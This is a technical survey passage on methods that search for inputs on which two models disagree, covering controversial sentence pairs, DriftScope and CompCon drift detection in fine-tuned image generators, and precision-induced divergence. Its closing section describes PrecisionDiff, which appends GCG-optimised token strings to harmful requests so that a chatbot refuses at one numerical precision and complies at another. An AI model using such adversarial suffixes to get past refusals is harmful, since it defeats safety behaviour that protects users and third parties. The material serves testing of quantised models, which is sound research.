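| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a" | −1.58 | 72 |
| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 3.24 | 208 |
| "canine reading Bh triv", then mostly punctuation | 4.62 | 18,840 |

Thompson and colleagues count a prompt as within the range of ordinary text if its cross-entropy is below 6 (a perplexity of about 400). This standard is loose, since the second prompt easily meets it.

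The search's results also depend heavily on chance. In 60 runs on the same neuron from different random prompts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. One cause is that EPO replaces only one token at a time. If a useful word consists of two tokens, inserting either one alone produces a non-word, and the search may never insert the other.

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) try to fix this in *ContextBench* by occasionally making larger changes. In one version, a language model rewrites the current prompts. In the other, a second model keeps the most important tokens and fills in the rest. Cardoso and colleagues' method, ADAPT, grows several groups of prompts separately and takes some of its replacements from the model's own predictions. It consistently did better than GCG and EPO on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model.

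Making the text more natural tends to weaken the result. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) searched for prompts that affect a model in the same way as a given prompt, and found that a fluency penalty made the match worse. The search can also satisfy the objective in an unintended way. Graham and colleagues used EPO to rewrite a sentence in a story about a politician's healthcare plan so that experts would find the plan "rash" instead of "sound". It produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache", which makes "rash" more likely, but in its medical sense.

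### Lowering a sentence's probability under only one model

EPO was built to study one model, but f could also be a difference between two models' outputs. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgements* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2023) compares two models differently, using the second model in place of the fluency penalty.

A language model can calculate the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so it can rank any two sentences. A controversial sentence pair is one that two models rank in opposite order. People can then judge which sentence is really more likely. This applies the idea behind the controversial images of 2020 to text.

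The search starts from a natural sentence n and looks for a new sentence s that solves

minimise log p(s | reject model)
subject to log p(s | accept model) ≥ log p(n | accept model)

The constraint is essential because, without it, the easiest way to lower a sentence's probability under one model is to scramble the sentence, which also lowers its probability under the other model.

In one example, Golan and colleagues started from "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" and compared GPT-2 with ELECTRA, two language models from 2019 and 2020. The search ran once in each direction:

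- With GPT-2 as the reject model and ELECTRA as the accept model, it produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys".
- With the roles swapped, it produced "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling", which GPT-2 rated slightly more probable than the original.

The two new sentences must form a controversial pair, because the models order them oppositely. For GPT-2, the Diddy sentence is at least as probable as the Luke sentence, which is more probable than the Nothing sentence. For ELECTRA, the order is reversed. This holds for any two models if each search lowers the probability it is meant to lower.

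The search, which doesn't use gradients, picks one of the eight positions, looks for the replacement word that lowers the reject model's probability the most without breaking the constraint, and moves on to another position. It stops after eight failed attempts in a row. For the smallest models, it tried all 29,157 words in the vocabulary each time. For GPT-2, it normally tried only words that GPT-2 assigned a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰ (about 1 in 22,000) given the preceding words.

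ELECTRA and three of the other models use the words on both sides of a gap, so they have no natural order in which to multiply probabilities. Golan and colleagues hid all eight words of a sentence, revealed them in a random order, and multiplied the probabilities of the words as they appeared. They repeated this for 100 orders and averaged the log probabilities.

### Nine models and 100 people

Golan and colleagues compared nine models. The two simplest, a 2-gram and a 3-gram model, only count how often sequences of two or three words occur. Two were recurrent networks (an RNN and an LSTM), which read a sentence one word at a time. The other five were transformers, the design behind today's chatbots: BERT, RoBERTa, XLM, ELECTRA and GPT-2.

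They recruited 100 native English speakers and split them into ten groups, each with its own set of sentence pairs. For each pair, participants chose the sentence they would be more likely to come across in speech or writing. The pairs were of four kinds:

- Random pairs of eight-word sentences from Reddit.
- Natural controversial pairs, also from Reddit, selected because two models disagreed about them.
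- Synthetic pairs, such as the Nothing and Diddy sentences.
- A synthetic sentence paired with the natural sentence it came from.

A model's accuracy is the share of choices in which the person picked the sentence that the model rated more probable. Except for random pairs, the table counts only pairs designed to test that model. The last row is further limited to pairs in which that model was the accept model. The noise ceiling is again the accuracy of predicting a person's choices from other people's answers.

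| Pairs | Accuracy of the models | Significantly below the noise ceiling | Share of pairs on which at least 9 of 10 people agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | All above 50%, with no significant differences | None | 52.2% |
| Natural controversial | GPT-2 and RoBERTa highest, 2-gram lowest | All except GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA | 36.6% |
| Synthetic | GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ahead of the other six; RNN, 3-gram and 2-gram far below 50% | All except GPT-2 | 60.0% |
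| Natural and synthetic | All below 50% | All | 67.6% |

The random sentence pairs could not distinguish even GPT-2 from a table of two-word counts. The preprint *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) reports that, on average, two models ranked 84.5% of these pairs the same way.

The accuracies on controversial pairs are useful for ranking the models, but not for judging how good any one of them is, because the average over all the models has to be 50%, as in Reznik and colleagues' experiment with four classifiers. GPT-2's accuracy was high partly because some of its opponents were weak. Across all the pairs in the experiment, GPT-2 still came first, followed by RoBERTa and ELECTRA, but every model was below the noise ceiling.

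### Where the strongest models failed

The pairs of natural and synthetic sentences reveal the most about the strong models. The accept model always assigns the synthetic sentence at least as high a probability as the original, so if its probabilities matched people's judgments, people would choose the synthetic sentence at least half the time. With GPT-2 as the accept model and the 2-gram model as the reject model, people chose the synthetic sentence in only 22 of 100 trials.

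In one of these trials, the search turned "I always cover for him and make excuses" into "We either wish for it or ourselves do". GPT-2 rated the second sentence only about 1.4 times as probable as the first, while the 2-gram model rated it several million times less probable. All ten people chose the first. A very weak model can therefore expose a fault in a much stronger one, because the search only needs the weak model to push the sentence away from normal English.

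When Golan and colleagues instead scored the reject model on the same pairs, no model was significantly below the noise ceiling. If any model's probability for a sentence had fallen, people usually agreed that the sentence had become less likely. So a sentence is probably odd if even one model gives it a low probability, but a high probability from one model doesn't guarantee that it is natural.

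The synthetic pairs also suggested some ways in which the models differ. GPT-2, the recurrent networks and the n-gram models favoured the sentence whose words were only loosely related in meaning more often than people did. ELECTRA did the opposite. XLM and ELECTRA tended to favour common words, while the RNN and n-gram models tended to favour rare ones. This analysis was done after the experiment, and the models were also trained on different text, so it doesn't explain why they differ in these ways.

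### Two ways to score sentences with the same model

Golan and colleagues also used the search to compare two ways of calculating a sentence's probability with the same weights. Their method reveals the words in random orders, as described above. The usual shortcut, called pseudo-log-likelihood, hides one token at a time and adds up each token's log probability given all the others.

On random sentences, the shortcut predicted people's choices at least as well as the other method. For each of three models, the researchers then synthesised 40 sentence pairs on which the two methods disagreed, and showed them to 30 people. The shortcut did far worse on these pairs. With RoBERTa, it gave a much higher score to "Stravinsky cupboard nanny contented burglar babysitting unsupervised bathtub" than to "In most other high priority packages were affected", although all 30 people chose the second.

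The shortcut fails because a long word consists of several tokens, and each is easy to guess when the others are visible. A string of long, unrelated words can therefore get a high score. The disagreement search found this serious fault, which had not shown up in ordinary sentences, and the sentences it produced made clear what the fault was.

### Selecting real sentences or making new ones

To find the natural controversial pairs, Golan and colleagues scored 231,725 eight-word sentences from Reddit with all nine models. They then used an optimisation program to choose 360 pairs of sentences, ten for each pair of models. In each pair of sentences, one model ranked the first sentence above its own median and the second as low as possible, while the other model did the reverse.

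Selection takes little compute because the same scores can be reused for every pair of models, whereas synthesis must be rerun for each pair and each sentence. For the smallest models, trying every word once at each of the eight positions takes about 233,000 evaluations, slightly more than it takes to score the whole Reddit collection.

Synthesis separated the models more clearly, though, and people agreed more often about synthetic pairs. One reason is that a synthetic pair may contain one passable sentence and one that is obviously broken, such as "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope", whereas people wrote both sentences in a natural pair. In one natural pair, GPT-2 ranked "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" above "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand", but all ten people chose the sentence about rust. Anyone who hasn't heard of Vernon Roche, a video game character, would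 probably do the same. GPT-2's ranking differs from human judgment here, but it isn't clearly wrong about what people write on Reddit.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to selection, because Golan and colleagues synthesised 100 sets of sentences for each pair of models and tested only the ten most controversial, subject to a rule that kept the starting sentences varied. A much larger collection of real sentences might also have narrowed the gap. Thompson and colleagues found something similar with a single model. EPO beat a scan of 100 million tokens of real text at finding text that pushed the model's internal activations in a random direction, but the scan did slightly better when they allowed only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6.

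Selecting real text is the better starting point for learning how two models will differ in everyday use. Synthesizing text is more useful when real text no longer distinguishes the models, or for learning how they behave on unusual input.

### Newer language models

GPT-2 is very old by 2026 standards, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. A stronger model might well reject the broken sentences that GPT-2 accepted. In *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences* (2025), 126 people compared 500 pairs of sentences for naturalness. GPT-2 and OLMo 7B models matched their judgments best, ahead of Llama-3 and Mistral models, and further training to follow instructions often made the match worse. This suggests that newer models aren't automatically closer to people on this task, but it doesn't settle the question because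 the pairs weren't chosen to make models disagree.

Researchers have applied the selection method to chatbots, whose users care more about answers than about sentence probabilities. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, compared eight chatbots on four kinds of task, with 30,000 instructions for each. For each pair of chatbots, they chose ten dissimilar instructions that produced answers with very different meanings. People then picked the better answer to each instruction.

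They compared this with other ways of choosing ten instructions for mathematical reasoning. Their method ranked seven chatbots in the same order as a standard test with about 8,000 questions, except that the bottom two were swapped. Choosing instructions by KL divergence wrongly put GPT-3.5-Turbo ahead of GPT-4-Turbo. On writing tasks, nine of the ten instructions that KL divergence selected were about poetry, where two models can easily write different lines without either being wrong.

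Feng and colleagues' own method has a milder form of the same problem. Most of the writing instructions it selected were open-ended, and people tended to prefer the longer answer.

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, return to ranking two texts, this time with ten reward models. For a question with two possible answers, a₁ and a₂, the difference objective is

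J = |[s_A(a₁) − s_A(a₂)] − [s_B(a₁) − s_B(a₂)]|

where s_A and s_B are the scores from the two reward models, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They selected 450 pairs of answers from a pool covering 1,000 questions, and used the chatbot Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. In a check on 200 pairs, it agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time. Over five runs with different questions and answers, the ranking of the reward models changed much less than it did with randomly chosen pairs.

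This objective doesn't require the two reward models to rank the answers in opposite order. If model A scores a₁ 0.9 higher than a₂ and model B scores it 0.1 higher, J is 0.8, even though both prefer a₁. If A scores a₁ higher by 0.4 and B scores a₂ higher by 0.3, their rankings are opposite, but J is only 0.7. Golan and colleagues' constraint guarantees opposite rankings whenever both searches succeed.

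## Words on which a text-to-image model has changed after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further on new data. People fine-tune text-to-image models to add a new subject, such as a particular dog, or to remove one, such as nudity. They usually then check only whether the intended change worked. Laria and colleagues built DriftScope to find other changes. It searches for words that the base model and the fine-tuned model process differently.

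### Why average scores miss the damage

Developers often judge image generators by FID and KID, two scores that compare the overall statistics of many generated pictures with those of real ones. Laria and colleagues found that both scores stayed flat after fine-tuning, while zero-shot accuracy fell by up to 18.9 percentage points for some classes. Zero-shot accuracy measures how well photographs can be labeled using only what the generator has learned about each class name. FID and KID changed only once the model was almost unusable.

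A loss like this is easy to miss in an average. If accuracy on one of 100 classes falls by 18.9 points and the others don't change, mean accuracy falls by only 0.19 points.

Testing each class separately would reveal the loss only for classes on the tester's list. *Assessing Open-world Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization* (2024), an earlier study led by Laria, notes that research on forgetting traditionally used a fixed set of classes. A text-to-image model covers so many concepts that it is hard to assess what it has lost. According to the study's project page, zero-shot classification dropped by up to 60%, and colour and texture also changed.

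### How DriftScope finds a word

DriftScope starts with a template such as "A photo of a ___" and looks for a word to fill the gap. The searches in the previous section changed words by trying out replacements. DriftScope adjusts a soft prompt instead, which is a sequence of embeddings that need not match any real words. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, learned soft prompts by backpropagation to steer a frozen language model towards a task. Here the soft prompt steers a language model towards words that separate the two image generators:

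1. Put the soft prompt in front of the template and feed both to a masked language model, which is trained to guess missing words.
2. Choose a word from its guesses and complete the template.
3. Give the completed sentence to both image generators, start them from the same random noise, and run the first four denoising steps.
4. Measure how far apart their internal attention maps are.
5. Follow the gradient of that difference back through both generators and the language model, adjust the soft prompt, and repeat.

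The weights of all three models stay fixed. The language model assigns higher probability to words that fit the sentence, so the search tends to return ordinary nouns rather than gibberish.

The difficulty is in the second step, since choosing a word is a jump with no gradient. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replace the choice with a set of weights:

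yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

Here πᵢ is the probability of word i, gᵢ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, and τ is a constant called the temperature. Picking the word with the largest log πᵢ + gᵢ is equivalent to sampling a word according to its probability. The formula replaces that single choice with weights that add up to one and change smoothly with the probabilities, so it has a gradient.

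Suppose the language model gives "dog" a probability of 0.5, "car" 0.3 and "bible" 0.2, and the noise is 0.1, 0.9 and −0.2. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.38, 0.51 and 0.11. At a temperature of 0.1, they are 0.05, 0.95 and almost zero, which is close to choosing "car". A low temperature therefore gives a mixture closer to a single real word, but according to Jang and colleagues it also makes the gradient noisier.

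Nobody could type a blend of "car", "dog" and "bible" as a single word. Jang and colleagues describe a variant, called straight-through, that uses only the highest-weighted word when running the model forward and keeps the smooth weights for computing the gradient. The generators then always receive a real word, but the gradient is only approximate.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) had already used a soft prompt, a masked language model and Gumbel-Softmax to find words whose generated images strongly activate a single classifier. Because the language model and the image generator have different vocabularies, DEXTER translates between them with a fixed table of zeros and ones. A word with no counterpart gets a row of zeros, so the search learns to avoid it. DriftScope uses a similar table.

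In DEXTER's early experiments, the gradient shrank so much before reaching the soft prompt that the search slowed down or failed. Carnemolla and colleagues fixed this by also rewarding the language model for predicting the words that had worked best so far. DriftScope's gradient has a shorter path because it starts from maps inside the generators after at most four steps, rather than from a classifier's output on a finished picture.

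### What the attention maps measure

A text-to-image model uses cross-attention to let the words of the prompt influence the picture. Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the change that one such layer makes to the picture as

Δz = A · (c·W_OV),  where A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

The array c holds the embeddings of the words. Q is computed from the partly denoised picture and K from the words, and d is the number of entries in each row of K. A is the attention map, which gives the influence of each word at each position in the picture. The matrix W_OV turns each word into the visual features that it adds at those positions.

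DriftScope compares only the maps. For a prompt p, its difference objective is

D(p) = (1/S) Σₛ Σₗ ‖Aₗ(base, p, zₛ) − Aₗ(fine-tuned, p, zₛ)‖₁

where zₛ is one of S fixed samples of starting noise, known as seeds, l runs over the chosen layers, and ‖·‖₁ is the summed absolute difference, also called the L1 difference. The formula adds up the layers where the paper's text speaks of averaging over them, but this doesn't affect which prompt scores highest.

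At each position, the weights on the words add up to 1, so the L1 difference between the two models' weights can't exceed 2. Suppose the base model puts 0.6 of the weight on "seal" and 0.4 on the rest of the prompt. If the fine-tuned model lowers the weight on "seal" to 0.2 and spreads the 0.4 it removed over the other words, the L1 difference at that position is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. As written, the formula also gives more weight to detailed maps, because a 64 × 64 map has 64 times as many positions as an 8 × 8 one.

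DriftScope assigns all of D to the word that fills the gap, even though D covers every word in the prompt. Laria and colleagues chose this to capture how the models process the entire scene. So in the template "A photo of a dirty ___", a change in how the model handles "dirty" counts towards the noun's score.

### Why both models start from the same noise

A text-to-image model draws a different picture for each sample of starting noise. Given different noise, the base model might draw a seal on the left and the fine-tuned model one on the right, and their maps would differ a lot even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. The search would then favour words whose pictures vary most. With shared seeds, two identical models produce identical maps, so D is exactly zero and any value above zero comes from a difference in the weights.

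This works only if the two models turn the same noise into similar pictures, which they often do. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared seven diffusion models trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using samplers that add no further randomness. Even for the least similar pair of models, about 70% of the pictures made from the same noise were near-copies by the paper's measure. GANs and variational autoencoders didn't show this consistency. A base model and its fine-tuned copy share most of their training, so they are probably at least as similar.

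Shared seeds also reduce the number of pictures needed for a comparison. The variance of a difference is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2·Cov(X, Y)

Suppose the brightness of each model's pictures has a variance of 1. With separate seeds, the difference in brightness between the two models' pictures has a variance of 2. If sharing seeds produces a correlation of 0.9, that variance falls to 0.2, and ten pairs of pictures are as informative about the average difference as 100 pairs with separate seeds. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions* (Maliha and Hougen, 2026) uses the same control within one model, removing a single word from the prompt and keeping the seed fixed so that any change in the picture comes from that word.

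DriftScope averages over several seeds because a word might separate the models from one particular sample of noise and hardly any other.

### What DriftScope found

Laria and colleagues tested three methods of erasing a concept (ESD, SPM and Scissorhands) on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They also tested DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject from a few pictures, on three later versions of Stable Diffusion. When the subject was a dog, DreamBooth used five photographs. The researchers chose six concepts for each combination of method and model.

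For every concept, they ran the search from 100 starting points on each of five templates and kept the five most frequent words among the 500 results, which they call high-drift words. They also reversed the objective to find five low-drift words, on which the maps differed least. They then generated 100 pictures per word with each model, using the same seeds.

The table compares the resulting pairs of pictures. CLIP similarity is 1 for identical pictures. LPIPS uses a pretrained network to measure visible difference, so a higher score means the pictures are less alike. Q-Eval rates a picture's quality and how well it matches the prompt.

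| Method and model | CLIP similarity: high-drift, low-drift | LPIPS: high-drift, low-drift | Q-Eval: high-drift, low-drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM, SD 1.4 | 0.88, 0.96 | 0.33, 0.14 | 0.50, 0.43 |
| ESD, SD 1.4 | 0.72, 0.79 | 0.57, 0.52 | 0.41, 0.41 |
| Scissorhands, SD 1.4 | 0.56, 0.62 | 0.82, 0.78 | 0.12, 0.19 |
| DreamBooth, SD 1.5 | 0.81, 0.85 | 0.51, 0.44 | 0.52, 0.56 |
| DreamBooth, SD 2.1 | 0.81, 0.84 | 0.54, 0.50 | 0.39, 0.42 |
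| DreamBooth, SD 3.5 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.54, 0.53 | 0.69, 0.71 |

The search worked best on SPM. The gap in CLIP similarity between high-drift and low-drift words was nearly as large for ESD (0.07) as for SPM (0.08), but ESD had changed even the low-drift words a lot. Measured by how far CLIP similarity fell below its value for identical pictures, SPM had changed high-drift words three times as much as low-drift words, while ESD had changed them only a third more. LPIPS shows the same difference between the two methods.

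Scissorhands damaged the model so badly that its pictures were poor for both sets of words. Laria and colleagues warn that attention maps carry little information about individual concepts in a model this damaged.

Some of the words are exactly what one would expect, which is a useful check on the method. When SPM erased churches, the high-drift words included "church", "sermon" and "priest", and when it erased Van Gogh's style they included "painter" and "picasso". Others would be hard to guess:

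- Erasing garbage with SPM affected "truck", "bus" and "opera".
- Erasing nudity with ESD affected "seal", which changed from a marine animal to the outside of a house, and "boyfriend", which changed from a portrait to a sketch.
- Teaching Stable Diffusion 3.5 a dog affected "bible", "dragon" and "devil".

The search also worked with longer, realistic prompts. With one of them, it identified "Facebook" as a high-drift word after Stable Diffusion 2.1 had been fine-tuned on the dog.

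### How far the results support DriftScope

Laria and colleagues say that the affected words depend on the concept taught or erased. This seems right for SPM, but much less so for some of the other methods. "Blond" and "blonde" appear both when ESD erased garbage and when it erased tench, a kind of fish. They also list "book" and "calendar" as words affected by erasing tench, but these came from Scissorhands, whose results they say to treat with caution. "Meeting" appears in the Scissorhands lists for four of the six concepts.

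The lists for Stable Diffusion 3.5 are the most worrying. After the model learned a particular car, "girl", "woman", "man" and "boy" were among both the five high-drift words and the five low-drift words. At least two words appear in both lists for five of the six concepts taught to this model. In the other five rows of the table, only one word appears in both lists for any concept.

A word can be in both lists because DriftScope ranks words by how often the search ends on them, not by their average score. If the objective hardly guides the search, the searches for high-drift and low-drift words may both return words that the language model readily suggests after "A photo of a". This would also explain why the two groups of words had the same CLIP similarity. Stable Diffusion 3.5 processes words and image patches together instead of in separate cross-attention layers, so its attention maps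 may be less suitable for this method.

The experiments compare high-drift words with low-drift words, but not with random ones. For SPM, a similarity of 0.95 for random words would show that the search finds unusually large changes, while 0.88 would show that it is only good at finding words that haven't changed. A better comparison would be to generate ten pictures of each of 1,000 common nouns with each model, using the same seeds for both, and rank the nouns by how much the pictures differ between models. This requires 20,000 pictures but no gradients, and it measures visible change directly.

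A difference in attention maps also need not produce a visible difference, and a large visible difference may come with only a small change in the maps. Bae and colleagues removed concepts from a model's pictures by deleting 15% to 20% of the components of W_OV, chosen for their link to the concept. This edit doesn't touch the weights that produce the maps, so the maps change only indirectly, as the picture changes. DriftScope could therefore underestimate a large visible change. Stopping after four denoising steps may also make it underestimate changes, because those steps mostly settle the broad content of a picture, and the 2024 study found changes in texture and colour too. Laria and colleagues could test this by computing D for a few hundred ordinary words and checking how well it predicts the difference between finished pictures.

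Laria and colleagues' picture scores show change more clearly than damage. SPM's Q-Eval score was higher for the words that had changed most. The researchers also conclude that Stable Diffusion 3.5 resists damage better than 2.1, because it scored 0.69 on high-drift words and 2.1 scored 0.39. But the gap is about as wide for low-drift words (0.71 and 0.42), and they give no scores for the base models, so 3.5 may simply draw better pictures.

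The abstract's claim that DriftScope needs no access to the models' internals is misleading, because the method uses attention maps, which are internal values, and follows the gradient through both generators, which requires their weights. Someone who fine-tunes an open model has the maps and the weights, but a customer of a commercial image service has neither.

### CompCon: describing what changed

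DriftScope returns only a word, so someone still has to look at the images to see how they differ. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) introduces CompCon, a method that describes both something that appears in one model's images but not the other's and the kind of prompt that causes it. For example, PixArt generated flames for prompts about strong emotions, but SDXL-Lightning did not.

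CompCon needs no gradients or weights. It first shows GPT-4o, a model that can read text and pictures, the two generators' pictures for 50 prompts and asks what appears more in one set. It then checks each suggestion a on the pictures for every prompt with CLIP. A prompt counts as diverging if

s(a, I₁) > t  and  s(a, I₁) − s(a, I₂) > δ

where s is the CLIP similarity between the suggestion and a model's pictures, I₁ and I₂ are the pictures from the two models, and t and δ are thresholds. The first condition requires the attribute to be present in one model's pictures, and the second requires it to be clearly weaker in the other's.

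To find the kind of prompt responsible, CompCon uses an evolutionary search:

1. GPT-4o reads prompts that diverge and prompts that don't, and describes what the diverging ones have in common.
2. It writes 25 new prompts that fit the description without mentioning the attribute.
3. Both generators draw them, and CLIP checks which ones diverge.
4. The new prompts join the collection, and the next round starts from there.

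CompCon keeps the description that produced the highest share of diverging prompts. The prompts may not mention the attribute, because a prompt that asks for flames would reveal little about what a model associates with anger.

Repeating the search considerably raised the share of diverging prompts on real models. Between the first and last rounds, the share rose from 8% to 52% for wet streets, which PixArt drew for sad or lonely city scenes. It rose from 12% to 76% for circular mandala designs and from 8% to 44% for decay. Each round had only 25 prompts, so 8% is two prompts and the exact figures are uncertain.

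CompCon also found differences in how the models depict people. PixArt drew old men for traditional professions, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew significantly more African American people in media jobs.

Nobody knows the full list of differences between two real models, so Dunlap and colleagues made a benchmark with 60 known differences. They used a single generator and added an attribute, such as neon colours in a peaceful scene, to one prompt in each pair. CompCon's top suggestion for the attribute scored 0.60 out of 1, compared with 0.47 for VisDiff, an earlier method of describing differences between sets of images, and 0.08 for GPT-4o working from captions alone. CompCon's top description of the prompts scored 0.59 after one round and 0.64 after five.

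GPT-4o helped write the benchmark, ran the search and judged the answers, which could favour CompCon, but its judgments agreed with people's almost as well as people's agreed with one another. Attributes that someone asked for may also be easier to see than those that arise on their own.

Dunlap and colleagues also checked for false alarms by giving CompCon random attributes. At most 1% of prompts then counted as diverging, compared with 15% for real attributes. Laria and colleagues could have done a similar check with random words.

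The search costs about $0.50 to find the attributes and $0.02 for each further round on one of them, not counting the cost of generating the pictures. It can find only differences that GPT-4o detects in the pictures and CLIP can confirm. Dunlap and colleagues mostly compared generators from different developers, which probably differ more than a model does after fine-tuning on five photographs of a dog. Laria and colleagues cite CompCon but don't report running it on their fine-tuned models, so it is unclear which method would find more differences in those models.

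*PromptSplit* (Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia, 2026) looks for patterns in outputs that two models have already produced, without searching for inputs. It defines the similarity of two prompt–output pairs as the similarity of their prompts multiplied by the similarity of their outputs, so two pairs count as similar only if both their prompts and their outputs are similar. It uses the main eigenvectors of the difference between two covariance matrices to look for groups of pairs that are common for one model and rare for the other.

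PromptSplit also works on language models. In a comparison of Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 on trivia questions, it found a group of questions about film and television roles that Qwen 3 kept answering with "Morgan Freeman", including one about who voiced Gaston in *Beauty and the Beast*. Gemma 3 gave a different name each time, though its answers in the examples shown were also wrong. PromptSplit can find such a pattern only if the question set contains enough questions of that kind.

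## The same model at two numerical precisions

Two copies of a model can give different answers without any retraining if one stores and processes the weights with more rounding than the other. Developers often test a model at one precision and release it at a lower one, which needs less memory and can run faster.

### How rounding changes an answer

Large language models commonly run in one of two 16-bit formats. FP16 stores ten binary digits after the leading one, while BF16 stores seven and covers a wider range of sizes. Near 5, neighbouring numbers are about 0.004 apart in FP16 and 0.031 apart in BF16.

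Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of addition. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.0078. Starting with 1 gives exactly 1, because each small number alone is too small to move the total to the next available value. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result. Different hardware setups add numbers in different orders, so a model can produce different outputs even when its precision stays the same.

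Quantisation usually goes further and stores the weights as small whole numbers. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) simulates a scheme that rounds each weight to one of a set of evenly spaced values between the minimum and maximum of its group. If a group runs from −0.15 to 0.15, 4 bits allow 16 values spaced 0.02 apart, and a weight of 0.034 becomes 0.03. With 8 bits there are 256 values, about 0.001 apart.

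These errors carry through to the logits. Suppose a model uses greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest logit, and gives "have" a logit of 5.02 and "know" a logit of 5.00. If rounding lowers only the first logit by 0.03, to 4.99, the model picks "know" instead. The probabilities hardly change. If these were the only two tokens, the probability of "have" would fall from 50.5% to 49.8%. If rounding lowers both logits by 0.03, the model still picks "have". It also picks "have" if "know" starts at 4.00, because the error is far too small to close the gap.

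Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) state in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that the chosen token changes exactly when rounding raises another token's logit, relative to the leader's, by more than the leader's original lead. They measured a typical difference of 0.026 per logit between BF16 and FP16 in TinyLlama, a small chatbot, so an error of 0.03 is realistic.

### How one token changes the rest of the text

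Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model continues differently after "I have" than after "I know". Yuan and colleagues show the probabilities of these two words in two BF16 runs of one model on the same question. In one run "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in the other "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

Such near-ties are common enough to affect most long answers. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that in BF16 the top two tokens were exactly tied at a median of 1.16% of steps. If each step had a 1% chance of producing a different token, a 300-token answer would have only a 5% chance of staying the same.

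Models that reason at length before answering are especially sensitive to numerical precision. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a maths competition test in 12 hardware setups. In BF16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. In FP32, neither varied.

### DiffChaser: searching for near-ties in image classifiers

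The first tools for finding these disagreements were built for image classifiers that developers had compressed for use on phones. Such classifiers rarely disagree with their originals on ordinary test images. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that three 8-bit classifiers disagreed with their originals on at most 0.62% of test images.

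Xie, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *DiffChaser*, reasoned that a classifier and its compressed copy have almost the same decision boundaries, so any disagreement must lie close to them. Their tool makes a population of slightly noisy versions of an image and scores each by

|highest logit − second-highest logit|

A lower score means a closer tie. A genetic algorithm then mixes and alters the best-scoring images until the two networks disagree.

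Xie and colleagues tested DiffChaser on three small classifiers whose weights they had cut from 32 to 16 bits. It found a disagreement from all 100 starting images for each classifier. DeepXplore succeeded on 1% to 21% of them, and TensorFuzz, a tool that looks for inputs that put a network in a new internal state, on 0% to 40%. DeepXplore probably did poorly because the gradients of two near copies almost cancel when subtracted, which leaves little to guide the search. The gap between one network's top two logits still gives the search a clear direction.

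DiffChaser also found disagreements when Xie and colleagues converted the classifiers to phone formats without quantising them. It succeeded on 4% to 18% of starting images with TensorFlow Lite and 85% to 100% with Apple's CoreML. When a classifier's top two classes are nearly tied, any small difference in the arithmetic can change which one it picks.

Tian and colleagues object that DiffChaser's score doesn't measure the difference between the two networks. Their tool, DFLARE, scores an input by how far apart the two networks' outputs are, and gives a higher score if the input produces a new combination of outputs. It needed an average of 25 queries to find a disagreement, compared with 3,642 for DiffChaser. Some of the reduction comes from altering one image at a time instead of a whole population, so the comparison doesn't show how much the better score contributed. Neither tool uses gradients,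 which are undefined for networks with integer weights and which phone software seldom provides.

### PrecisionDiff: one copy refuses and the other complies

Wang and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots with a tool called PrecisionDiff. They compared BF16 with FP16, BF16 with 16-bit integers, and 16-bit integers with 8-bit integers. The main experiments used Llama-2, Vicuna, Mistral and Guanaco, four open chatbots with about 7 billion parameters each. The search added a string of tokens to each of 50 harmful requests to make the model refuse at one precision and comply at the other.

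Wang and colleagues minimise the sum of two losses, which is the same as maximising

J(x) = log P_A(compliant opening | x) + log P_B(refusal | x)

where A and B are the two copies and x is the request with the added tokens. The two openings are fixed in advance.

Maximizing this objective leads to near-ties. Suppose the two copies were identical and could begin only with one of the two openings, complying with probability p. Then J = log p + log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5, so the search would move toward a tie even though the copies were identical. When the copies run at different precisions, rounding determines which side of the tie each one falls on.

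PrecisionDiff searches over tokens with a version of GCG, which uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens and then tests them by running the model. PrecisionDiff adds the gradients from the two copies together and smooths them over successive rounds. After each round, it checks whether the copies disagree.

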